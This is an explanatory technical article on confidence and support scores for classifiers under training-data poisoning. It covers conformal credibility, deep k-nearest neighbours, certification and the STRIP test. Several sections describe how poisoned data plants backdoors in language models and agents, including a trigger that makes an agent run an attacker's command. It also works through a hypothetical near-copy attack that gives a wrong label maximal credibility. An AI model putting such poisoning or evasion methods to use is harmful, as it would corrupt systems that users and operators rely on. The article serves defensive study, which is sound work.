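# Confidence and support measures for predictions under training-data poisoning

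## What a support score is, and why poisoned data threatens it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs of road signs into several dozen types. Developers build most classifiers today by machine learning, fitting the program's parameters to a large set of labelled examples called the training data. The finished model returns a label for any input, even one that resembles nothing in the training data. A support score is a number returned with the label that measures how strongly the training data supports that label for that input. An operator can set a threshold and have the system withhold the label when the score falls below it, which researchers call abstention, or send those cases to a person.

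Relying on a support score means trusting the training data, which is often untrustworthy. Developers collect much of it from the public web, contractors or users, and anyone who can contribute to those sources may be able to plant examples that support a wrong answer. Training-data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. It can also change the score meant to catch the mistake.

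### Admission control

Much of the case for checking support before releasing a prediction comes from a keynote at a computer-security workshop in October 2018. The written version, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), compares machine learning with Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles for secure computer systems. One of these principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it is explicitly granted. Classifiers do the reverse by returning a prediction for any input. Papernot's example is a medical insurer's model that labels patients as high risk for cancer, high risk for diabetes or low risk. Given the records of a patient who is only nearsighted, the model still returns one of these labels, because nothing checks whether the records are a sensible input for it.

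Papernot proposed admission control. The operator runs the model in a sandbox, isolated from the user, and examines each input together with its output. The pair leaves the sandbox only if a score indicates that the model's training data covers this kind of input. Operating systems use a similar component, the reference monitor, to check every request for a protected resource. A reference monitor can usually identify who made the request, but many prediction services barely authenticate their users, so admission control has to rely on the query itself. Papernot conceded that this is hard because nobody knows the true distribution of legitimate inputs, and that catching more malicious inputs usually means rejecting more legitimate ones.

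Papernot thought the model's own confidence was a poor choice of score because of how neural networks produce it, even though it is the obvious one to use and requires no extra computation.

### Softmax confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier first computes one unbounded number per class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1:

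probability of class j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax confidence is the largest probability that the softmax function assigns to any class. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 keeps the ranking of the classes the same but raises the confidence to 0.95. An adversary who can alter the input can often increase the logits in this way, and Papernot's first objection was that such an adversary therefore controls the confidence.

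The second objection would hold even without an adversary. The softmax divides a fixed total among the model's classes, so one class can score well above the others even when the training data contains nothing relevant to the input. The nearsighted patient could easily get a confident answer. Papernot wanted to measure support directly by searching the training data for examples that the network processes similarly and checking whether their labels agree with the prediction. Deep k-nearest neighbours, a method he had published earlier the same year with Patrick McDaniel, does this. Their paper, *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small deliberate perturbation that makes the model err. Networks often assign higher confidence to the wrong label on such an input than they gave to the right label on the original.

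A standard test of confidence scores is whether they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predictions are correct. For example, 80% of the predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from this. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the accuracy (the share of correct predictions), and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 51 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 26 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

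A model can have a low calibration error and still give uninformative confidence scores. If it outputs 0.9 for every input and is right nine times in ten, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't distinguish the wrong predictions from the right ones. Papernot and McDaniel found a mild version of this problem on three image sets (handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs). Softmax confidence tracked accuracy reasonably well on ordinary test images, but nearly all of the scores were above 0.8, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold. Calibration is also an average over a test sample, so it guarantees nothing about an input that somebody chose to fool the model.

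### Conformal prediction

Several of the scores in this field use techniques from conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed. It converts almost any raw score into a p-value, which here is the share of earlier examples that looked at least as odd as the new one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, which is why it appeals to people who want guarantees for neural networks.

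The version in common use is split (or inductive) conformal prediction. It goes like this:

1. The developer keeps some labelled examples out of training. These form the calibration set, and the model trains on the rest.
2. The developer chooses a nonconformity score α(x, y), a number saying how unlike earlier labelled examples the input x is when paired with the label y. One simple choice is 1 minus the softmax probability of y. Papernot and McDaniel instead count the similar training examples whose label differs from y.
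3. The developer computes the score of each of the n calibration examples with its true label.
4. For a new input x, the system tries each possible label y in turn, computes α(x, y), and counts how many calibration scores are at least that large. The p-value of the label is (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new example itself. Papernot and McDaniel leave it out and divide the count by n. This makes little difference when the calibration set is large, but the exact guarantee requires the added 1.

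The prediction is the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and it is low when no label fits the earlier data. Conformal confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value, and it is high when the second-best label fits badly. The system can also return a prediction set, which contains every label with a p-value above a chosen ε.

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and the nonconformity score is 1 minus the softmax probability. The ten calibration scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. The model then receives a new photograph.

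| Label | Softmax probability | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Fox | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

The prediction is "cat", with credibility 0.45 and conformal confidence 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. The prediction set contains "cat" and "dog" at ε = 0.1, but only "cat" at ε = 0.2.

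For a photograph of a teapot, the softmax probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, so the nonconformity scores are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.69. For each of these, only one calibration score is at least as large, so every label gets a p-value of 2/11. The conformal confidence is 0.82, the same as for the cat, but the credibility has dropped to 0.18. Credibility is the measure to use for deciding whether the training data has anything to do with the input.

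Conformal prediction puts a raw score on a sound scale, but it can't make an irrelevant score relevant. If the network had given the teapot a softmax probability of 0.95 for "cat", the nonconformity would have been 0.05, all ten calibration scores would have been at least as large, and the credibility would have been 1, the highest possible value.

*Hedging predictions in machine learning* states that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, a guarantee called coverage. This guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, which *Model-free generalized fiducial inference* (2023) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

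If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, then the new example's score, computed with its true label, is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Ignoring ties, its p-value is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The set excludes the true label only if this p-value is ε or less, which happens with probability at most ε. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds.

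That argument holds even for a bad model, though its prediction sets will be large and uninformative. But it requires the new input to be drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, and an adversary tries to make it differ from them. The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so a method with 90% coverage can still fail every time on some rare kind of input.

### What the adversary may change

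An attacker can tamper with the test input, the training set or the calibration set. Papernot's argument for using support rather than softmax concerned test-time attacks, which change only the input to a trained model. In discussing the principle that a system should check every access, he also observed that a defender who cannot verify the training data is open to poisoning and may find fail-safe defaults difficult to implement.

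Poisoning the training set can move two things at once, the model and the body of examples that a support score consults. Poisoning the calibration set leaves the model alone and moves the yardstick. In the example above, suppose an adversary slips two mislabelled photographs into the calibration set, with nonconformity scores of 0.97 and 0.99. For the teapot there are now three calibration scores out of twelve at least as large as its own, and its credibility goes from 2/11 to 4/13, that is from 0.18 to 0.31. A system that abstained below 0.2 would now let the teapot through as a cat. (Prediction sets have attacks and guarantees of their own for this situation.)

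The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples that the adversary may add, remove or alter. A robustness claim means little without this budget. The permitted operations also matter, because an adversary who can only add web pages has less power than one who can edit the stored data.

Poisoned examples can also be either mislabelled or correctly labelled. In a label flip, the adversary changes an input's label but not the input itself, which a careful human reviewer could notice. Correctly labelled poison is harder to spot because a reviewer would agree with every label, and the harm comes from the choice of inputs or from small changes to them. An adversary can use either form for targeted poisoning, which aims to change the prediction on one chosen input while the model behaves normally elsewhere. Either form can also install a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the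 model's output whenever the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Backdoors are a problem for the notion of support because they can make the training data support a wrong label. For example, a training set might contain several hundred photographs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "fox". A new photograph of a cat with the same square then gets the label "fox", and hundreds of close matches in the training data support that label. A score that measures agreement with the training data could be accurate here and still allow a wrong answer through, because the fault is in the data.

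Papernot argued that whoever moves second has the easier job. With backdoors, that is the defender, who can examine the model after the attacker has committed to a poison. But he also endorsed the principle that security should not depend on a secret design. If the method for computing the support score is public, an attacker can test poison against it before planting any, and the defender loses some of this advantage.

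### How large a budget is realistic

For years, researchers studying the poisoning of large language models assumed that an adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Since larger models train on more text, this assumption implies that attacking them takes more poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the amount of clean text grew. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

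They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, with final rises above 200, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

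In the group's other experiments, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. The group resumed training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a trigger that switched its output from English to German, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They then fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

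The study has fairly serious limits, which the group acknowledged. Anthropic described the gibberish backdoor as low-stakes and left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor.

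*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that 250 poisoned documents are enough only for easy backdoors. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus was poisoned (by proportion, around half a million documents), the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary string that appears in users' own requests. With a rare string planted in the agent's context, it did so on 10.5% of prompts. The rate was zero in all five runs with 250 documents. One run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger reached 1.4%, but another with 50,000 reached only 0.8%.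 The results with fewer poisoned documents are therefore noisy, as each comes from a single training run.

The same experiments show that ordinary testing can miss poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. In 2018, Papernot suggested that a system that keeps learning could accept each new batch of data only if performance on held-out examples stayed roughly the same. Data that plants a backdoor like this one would probably pass that check.

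An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into a corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text posted as comments on web pages would get through. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations on stored copies, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters of an open training corpus. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this within reach of automated posting. But their estimate assumes that the attacker can post on every page with a detected comment section, and moderators and login requirements would presumably lower the success rate.

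Other ways to poison training data cost less. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

The number 250 does not transfer directly to support scores, because none of these experiments involved one and much of the work on such scores concerns image classifiers with far smaller training sets. But it is clearly realistic for an attacker to insert hundreds of poisoned examples into web data, and a defence that assumes poison will be a noticeable fraction of the training data relies on the wrong quantity.

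A defender can compute a support score from the full training set, a calibration set, a small trusted set that the defender assumes the adversary has not touched, or the votes of many models trained on separate parts of the data. A high score means only that the prediction agrees with that data. Before relying on a score, a defender therefore has to know which data it was computed from and whether the adversary can write to that data.

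## Counting agreeing neighbours in the training data

Papernot and McDaniel built deep k-nearest neighbours to flag inputs that are unfamiliar or that an attacker has altered. They tested it only on networks with clean training data, although poisoning could corrupt the neighbours it relies on.

### How the method works

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the output of the one before it into a new list of numbers, called a representation. In an image classifier, the early layers typically pick out simple shapes and colours, and the later layers combine these into something close to a class. Deep k-nearest neighbours leaves the training procedure alone and changes only what happens at prediction time:

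1. The developer trains the network as usual, runs every training example through it and stores the representation from each layer.
2. For a new input, the system finds the k training examples whose representations are closest to the input's, and does this separately at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel measured closeness by the angle between representations. They used an approximate search, locality-sensitive hashing, because some layers output tens of thousands of numbers.
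3. For each candidate label, the system counts the neighbours, over all the layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity score.
4. From these scores, the system computes the p-values and the credibility in the usual conformal way.

In symbols, the nonconformity of input x with label j is

α(x, j) = Σ over layers λ of (the number of the k neighbours at layer λ whose label is not j)

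Suppose the network has four layers and k is 75, so the system collects 300 neighbours. For a new image of a handwritten digit, 240 of these are 7s and 60 are 1s. The nonconformity of the label 7 is therefore 60. Of 750 calibration examples, 45 have a score of at least 60, so the p-value of 7 is 45/750 = 0.06. The nonconformity of the label 1 is 240, and if no calibration score is that high, its p-value is 0. The system returns 7 with a credibility of 0.06. The credibility is low even though four in five neighbours agree with the label, because 94% of the calibration examples had fewer dissenting neighbours.

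The method checks every layer because adversarial examples tend to change class gradually. The altered image still looks like the original, so its neighbours at the first layer mostly have the right label. The small perturbation grows as it passes through the network, and by the last layer the neighbours come from the wrong class. To get high credibility, an attacker has to make the neighbours come from the wrong class at every layer, including the early ones, where the representation is still close to the image itself.

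### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and 750 calibration examples for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). A third dataset, of traffic signs, had 850 calibration examples. The neighbour search hardly affected accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN.

They then gave the networks images that the training data did not cover. Some came from another dataset, and others were test images rotated by 45 degrees.

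| Network trained on | Test images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Animals and objects (CIFAR-10) | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was lower than softmax confidence in every case, as a support score should be. But the two columns are on different scales. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, while credibility can be zero. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds to reject the same share of ordinary images and then count how many unfamiliar images pass each threshold.

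High credibility was also informative. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where the method's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label, and they found images whose official label was wrong or at least debatable. The neighbours were more reliable than the official label in these cases because most of the training data was labelled correctly.

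On MNIST, two standard adversarial-example attacks each cut the plain network's accuracy to 0.7%. The neighbour vote recovered the right label for 94.4% of the inputs from one attack but only 16.8% from the other. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility. However, these attacks targeted only the network, and an attacker who knew about the neighbour search would target the search too.

Papernot and McDaniel therefore designed an adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of the defence. For each image, they picked a guide image from another class whose first-layer representation was already close, then perturbed the original until its first-layer representation nearly matched the guide's. The attack changed the method's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They did not consider this a serious failure of the defence, because many of the altered images looked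 ambiguous or had visibly turned into the wrong digit.

### A stronger attack on the input

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) argue in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that this attack was weaker than necessary. It forces the altered image to match one guide image closely, but an attacker only needs most of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, and it doesn't matter which ones.

The usual way to find adversarial examples is gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the error. This doesn't work directly on a neighbour vote, because a training example is either among the k nearest or it isn't. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the vote the same, so the attacker has no direction to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a smooth curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as a training example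 gets further from the input. They then chose 75 training images from a nearby wrong class and used gradient descent to move the input towards them at all layers at once. They assumed that the attacker knows everything, including the network, the training set and the calibration set.

On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%. The earlier adaptive attack reduced it to 88.91% under the same limit. With a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

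The attacked images had an average credibility of 0.10 when the limit was 0.2, compared with 0.66 for clean images. Sitawarin and Wagner tried rejecting images with credibility below 0.1. This lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, evidently with rejected images counted as errors, and still let through 28% of the attacked images when the limit was 0.2 and 43% when it was 0.3.

The drop in clean accuracy follows from the coverage guarantee. Credibility is never lower than the true label's p-value, so a threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about 10% of legitimate inputs on any dataset. Here it lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.3 to catch more attacks could reject up to 30% of legitimate inputs.

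These figures probably understate what an attacker could do, since Sitawarin and Wagner designed the attack to change the label with a small perturbation, not to maximise credibility. When the attack limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, successful attacks had an average credibility of 0.38. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a more robust way to detect adversarial examples than softmax confidence.

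These are all test-time attacks on a network with clean training data. The attacker has to move the input towards existing training examples, and the perturbation limit restricts how far the input can move. An adversary who can poison the training data can instead leave the input unchanged and move training examples towards it.

### Poisoning the neighbours

The numbers in this example are calculated for a hypothetical attack. An adversary wants the system to classify one particular image of a 7 as a 1, and adds 75 near-copies of the image to the training set, all labelled 1. If these are the input's 75 nearest neighbours at each of the four layers, then all 300 neighbours are labelled 1, and the label 1 has a nonconformity of 0. All 750 calibration scores are at least 0, so the p-value is 750/750 and the credibility is 1. The label 7 has a nonconformity of 300, the highest possible, and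 a p-value at or near 0.

The wrong answer therefore gets the highest credibility the method can give, so no threshold would reject it. The 75 images are only 0.125% of a training set of 60,000, the size of MNIST's, and an attacker can realistically get hundreds of poisoned examples into web data.

The attack can also work with fewer copies. Suppose the input's other neighbours are all genuine 7s. If n of the 75 neighbours at each layer are copies, the nonconformity is 4 × (75 − n) for the label 1 and 4 × n for the label 7. The wrong label has fewer dissenting neighbours than the right one once n reaches 38, but both counts are then so high that credibility would be close to zero. At n = 60, the wrong label has 60 dissenting neighbours, as in the earlier example, and a credibility of 0.06. The adversary would need slightly more than 60 copies to pass a threshold of 0.1.

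The calculation depends on several assumptions. The adversary must know the target input in advance, or at least have something very similar. That is plausible for someone who wants their own photograph or file to pass a check, but not for someone attacking strangers' inputs. The copies must also be closer to the target than any genuine training image at every layer. Exact copies always are, because they have the same representations as the target. How similar a near-copy must be depends on the network. Finally, the developer must not have removed near-duplicates from the training set, because removing them would defeat this simple form of the attack.

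Training on the copies probably helps the adversary further. A network that has learned to label the copies as 1 will tend to place both them and the target among the genuine 1s in its later layers. The adversary would then need the copies' votes mainly in the early layers.

Papernot and McDaniel recommended the neighbours as an explanation of each prediction, and a person who looked at them would immediately notice 75 almost identical 7s labelled 1. But a system that sends only low-credibility inputs to a person would never show anyone these neighbours.

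### Using neighbours to filter the training set

A defender can also use the same neighbour search to find poison before the network trains on it. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) proposes a filter for targeted attacks that use correctly labelled images. For example, an adversary might add slightly perturbed frog photographs to the training data so that the classifier mistakes one photograph of an aeroplane for a frog. The perturbed photographs still look like frogs to a person, but their representations in the network's second-to-last layer lie next to the aeroplane's. When the network trains on them, the region it labels "frog" expands to cover them and also takes in the aeroplane.

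The filter works because these frog images lie among aeroplane images in the second-to-last layer. For each training example, it finds the k nearest other examples in that layer and takes their most common label. If the example has a different label, the filter discards it.

Peri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They made 16 sets of 50 poisoned images designed to match the target's representation. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. They also tested an attack that surrounds the target with five poisoned images, using a much smaller training set of 500. With k = 50, the filter removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 sets and 4.3% of the clean ones. No attack succeeded after filtering in either experiment.

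Their rule of thumb is that k should be more than twice the number of poisoned examples, so that the poison can't form a majority in its own neighbourhood. If the filter uses k = 75, each near-copy's nearest neighbours include the 74 others, which all have the same wrong label, so the filter keeps it. With k = 5,000, those 74 are far outnumbered by genuine 7s, and the filter discards every near-copy. Peri and colleagues recommended setting k to between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class, which for MNIST would be at least 6,000.

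A larger k would also make the support score harder to poison, since the adversary would need more copies to fill the neighbourhood. But a large neighbourhood gives little support to legitimate inputs from small or unusual groups. Peri and colleagues had this problem with their filter, which worked less well when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the others. Duplicating the smaller class's examples until the classes were equal in size fixed it.

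In both experiments, the network that computed the representations had been trained on clean data. The defender therefore already had a trustworthy way to judge which images were similar and needed the filter only for new images.

In a later test, the filter was much worse at detecting poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran it on CIFAR-10 against three attacks with correctly labelled poison, each using 500 poisoned images, and set k to the number of examples per class. The filter removed on average only 19 to 219 of the 500, depending on the attack and perturbation strength, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean. Yet the attacks succeeded in only 0% to 20% of trials after filtering, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence.

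The attacks often failed even though most of the poison was still in place, which is odd. In the weakest version of one attack, the filter removed about 205 of 50,000 images, 19 of them poisoned, and the success rate dropped from 75% to 10%. The model's accuracy on clean images also dropped, from 94.9% to 89.7%, which is more than removing 0.4% of the training set should cause. The other defences in the comparison had similar accuracy losses on this attack, so the defended models may have differed from the undefended one in some other aspect of training, which could also explain part of the fall in attack success. Each setting also had only 20 trials. The detection counts are probably more reliable, and they suggest that the near-perfect results from 2019 do not carry over to other attacks and training set-ups.

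Work on larger models points to the same weakness of small neighbourhoods. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studies CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. It tests scores that flag a training example when it looks unusual compared with its nearest neighbours. Two of the scores worked fairly well when up to 5% of the data was poisoned. As the share rises, a poisoned example's nearest neighbours are more likely to be poisoned too, and the defender has to adjust k. At 10%, one score, based on local intrinsic dimensionality, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.0. This area is the probability that the score ranks a random poisoned example as more unusual than a random clean one, so the score consistently rated poisoned data as more normal than clean data.

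Poisoning can distort any of these local scores even when the poisoned examples are a tiny share of the whole training set, because the effect depends on how many of them lie near the input compared with k.

### Certifying the vote

Filters like these have no guarantee against an attack designed to get past them. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved such a guarantee for a plain vote among neighbours. Their classifier searches for neighbours in a single space instead of at every layer of a network, and returns the most common label among the k nearest training examples.

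Suppose the winning label a has s_a votes and the runner-up b has s_b. Ignoring a small correction for ties, the prediction stays the same as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

⌈(s_a − s_b) / 2⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This number is the certified radius. The proof is short. Adding, removing or altering one training example changes at most one of the k neighbours. In the worst case, a neighbour that voted for a gives way to one that votes for b, so the gap between the two labels shrinks by 2. The adversary needs enough changes to use up the whole gap. With k = 5,000, and 3,200 votes for a against 900 for b, the gap is 2,300 and the certified radius is 1,149.

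The theorem describes what poison can do to a clean training set, but an operator's training set may already contain poison. The result is still usable because it also applies in reverse, from the poisoned set to the clean one. If the radius computed from the operator's data is at least as large as the adversary's poisoning budget, the clean data would have given the same label.

This fits the near-copy calculation, in which 38 copies were enough to give the wrong label more votes than the right one. With k = 75, even a unanimous vote has a certified radius of only 37, so an operator who expects an adversary to plant 75 examples can't treat any prediction at this k as safe. The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable. If the clean data would have given a wrong answer, it guarantees the same wrong answer.

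Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and the theorem covers at a given budget. Raising k made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the budget grew, but lowered it when there was no poison. They also studied a variant in which every training example within a fixed distance of the input votes. This variant allows a tighter bound for groups of inputs, because an adversary might have enough poison to flip either of two predictions but not both. On MNIST, with 1,000 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of two methods that take votes among many trained models.

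### Why the features must be clean

The proof assumes that one poisoned example changes at most one neighbour. This is true only if poisoning doesn't change the distances between the input and the clean training examples. Those distances stay fixed when the system compares raw pixels or features computed by a fixed formula. Jia and colleagues used such a formula, histogram of oriented gradients, which summarises the directions of edges in each part of an image.

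The certificate does not apply if the features come from a network trained on the poisoned data, as they do in deep k-nearest neighbours. Training on even one additional example can change the network's parameters, and so the representation of every image. An adversary could then replace many of the input's neighbours at once without putting any poison near it, and no count of votes would limit the damage.

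If the network is fixed and comes from a trustworthy source, the same reasoning could in principle also bound the support score. Each poisoned example could take at most one neighbour's place at each layer, so with four layers it could change a nonconformity score by at most 4. The operator would have to allow for the same change in the calibration scores, since those also come from neighbours in the training set.

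The certificate is much more useful with good features. When Jia and colleagues replaced the edge features with those of a pre-trained CLIP model, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0%. They had to assume that nobody had poisoned CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. They left pre-trained networks out of their main experiments because such networks might be poisoned. A developer who downloads a feature extractor to get around poisoned training data may instead be exposed to poisoning in a much larger dataset that is harder to inspect.

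Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, avoids this by training the feature extractor on a separate dataset. In their main experiments, they used CIFAR-100, which shares no images with the training set under attack. The defender then checks 22 images from the suspect training set by hand: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed to be poisoned. Every other training image gets a score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average over the 22 checked images, where poisoned images count as 1, clean images count as 0, and images more similar to the one being scored get more weight. The defender removes images that score 0.5 or higher.

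On CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in every test without a trigger, and no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials. It was less effective against backdoors, whose triggers still worked on 13% to 46% of test images after cleaning, depending on the attack. The method also needs someone to find and confirm two poisoned images first, which is difficult when the labels are correct and the changes are small. An adversary who knew about the method could try to make the poison look less like the confirmed examples, and the method has no proven guarantee against this.

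*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) suggests that a detection guarantee could cover distance-based tests, including nearest-neighbour tests, under extra assumptions about how the data is distributed. It leaves the proof to future work, along with the question of how much clean data a defender would need.

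## Flagging inputs whose prediction is too stable

The nearest-neighbour scores use weak support as the warning sign, but with a backdoor the warning sign is unusually strong support. In the earlier example, the network learns to use the yellow square as very strong evidence for "fox". It then labels a cat photograph containing the square "fox" with high confidence, so a threshold that rejects low-confidence predictions accepts it.

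The strength of that evidence can also reveal the attack. A large enough change to an ordinary cat photograph changes the prediction, because the label depends on the cat. The label "fox" survives almost any change to the rest of the picture because it depends only on the square. Several detectors therefore perturb the input or the model and flag the input if the prediction barely changes.

### Blending the input with clean images

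Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed the test that later researchers usually take as their baseline. The defender needs some clean images and the class probabilities that the model outputs, but no access to the model's parameters or to any poisoned example. The test works like this:

1. The system draws N clean images at random and superimposes each one on a copy of the input. In the main experiments, N was 100.
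2. The model classifies every blended image. For each one, the system computes the Shannon entropy of the class probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which measures in bits how undecided the prediction is.
3. The system averages the N entropies.
4. If the average is at or below a threshold, the system rejects the input.

With ten classes, a uniform prediction has an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A prediction split evenly between two classes has 1 bit. If one class gets 0.99 and the other nine share the remaining 0.01 equally, the entropy is about 0.11 bits. Blends of two ordinary photographs tend to produce uncertain predictions with high entropy, while blends that contain a working trigger produce predictions with entropy close to zero.

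To set the threshold, the defender runs the test on clean images, fits a normal distribution to their scores and chooses a false-rejection rate, the share of clean inputs that the system may wrongly reject. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the clean images' scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. In that normal distribution, 1% of scores lie below about 0.27 bits, and Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.28.

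Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. At a false-rejection rate of 1%, the method detected every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and on MNIST with a heart-shaped trigger. With a small square trigger on MNIST, it missed 1.85% of triggered images. They wrote that a 1% false-rejection rate always kept the share of missed images below 1%, but their result for the square contradicts this.

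MNIST may be harder because the score averages the entropy of the model's prediction for each blend and ignores whether different blends get different labels. If 100 blends of a clean image were spread across ten labels, and the model gave each blend's label a probability of 0.99, the average would still be 0.11 bits and the system would reject the image. Clean MNIST digits averaged only about 0.2 bits, which left little room for a threshold between them and the triggered digits.

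The test also relies on the clean images being clean. Suppose an adversary could slip triggered images into the defender's set, and these scored about 0 bits. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, if one image in ten were triggered, the mean would fall to 0.87 and the standard deviation would rise to 0.41. The 1% threshold would then be slightly below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the system would never reject anything. (This calculation ignores the effect of the triggered images on the blends themselves.)

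### Triggers that depend on the input

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image and surviving the blending. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP works less well against a trigger that affects only certain classes. They planted such a trigger in a CIFAR-10 model to make it classify images from seven classes, including aeroplanes and cats, as "horse". The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had visibly different distributions, but a defender with only clean images would not know where to put the threshold. Blending probably weakens such a trigger because the model needs to recognise both the trigger and the original class.

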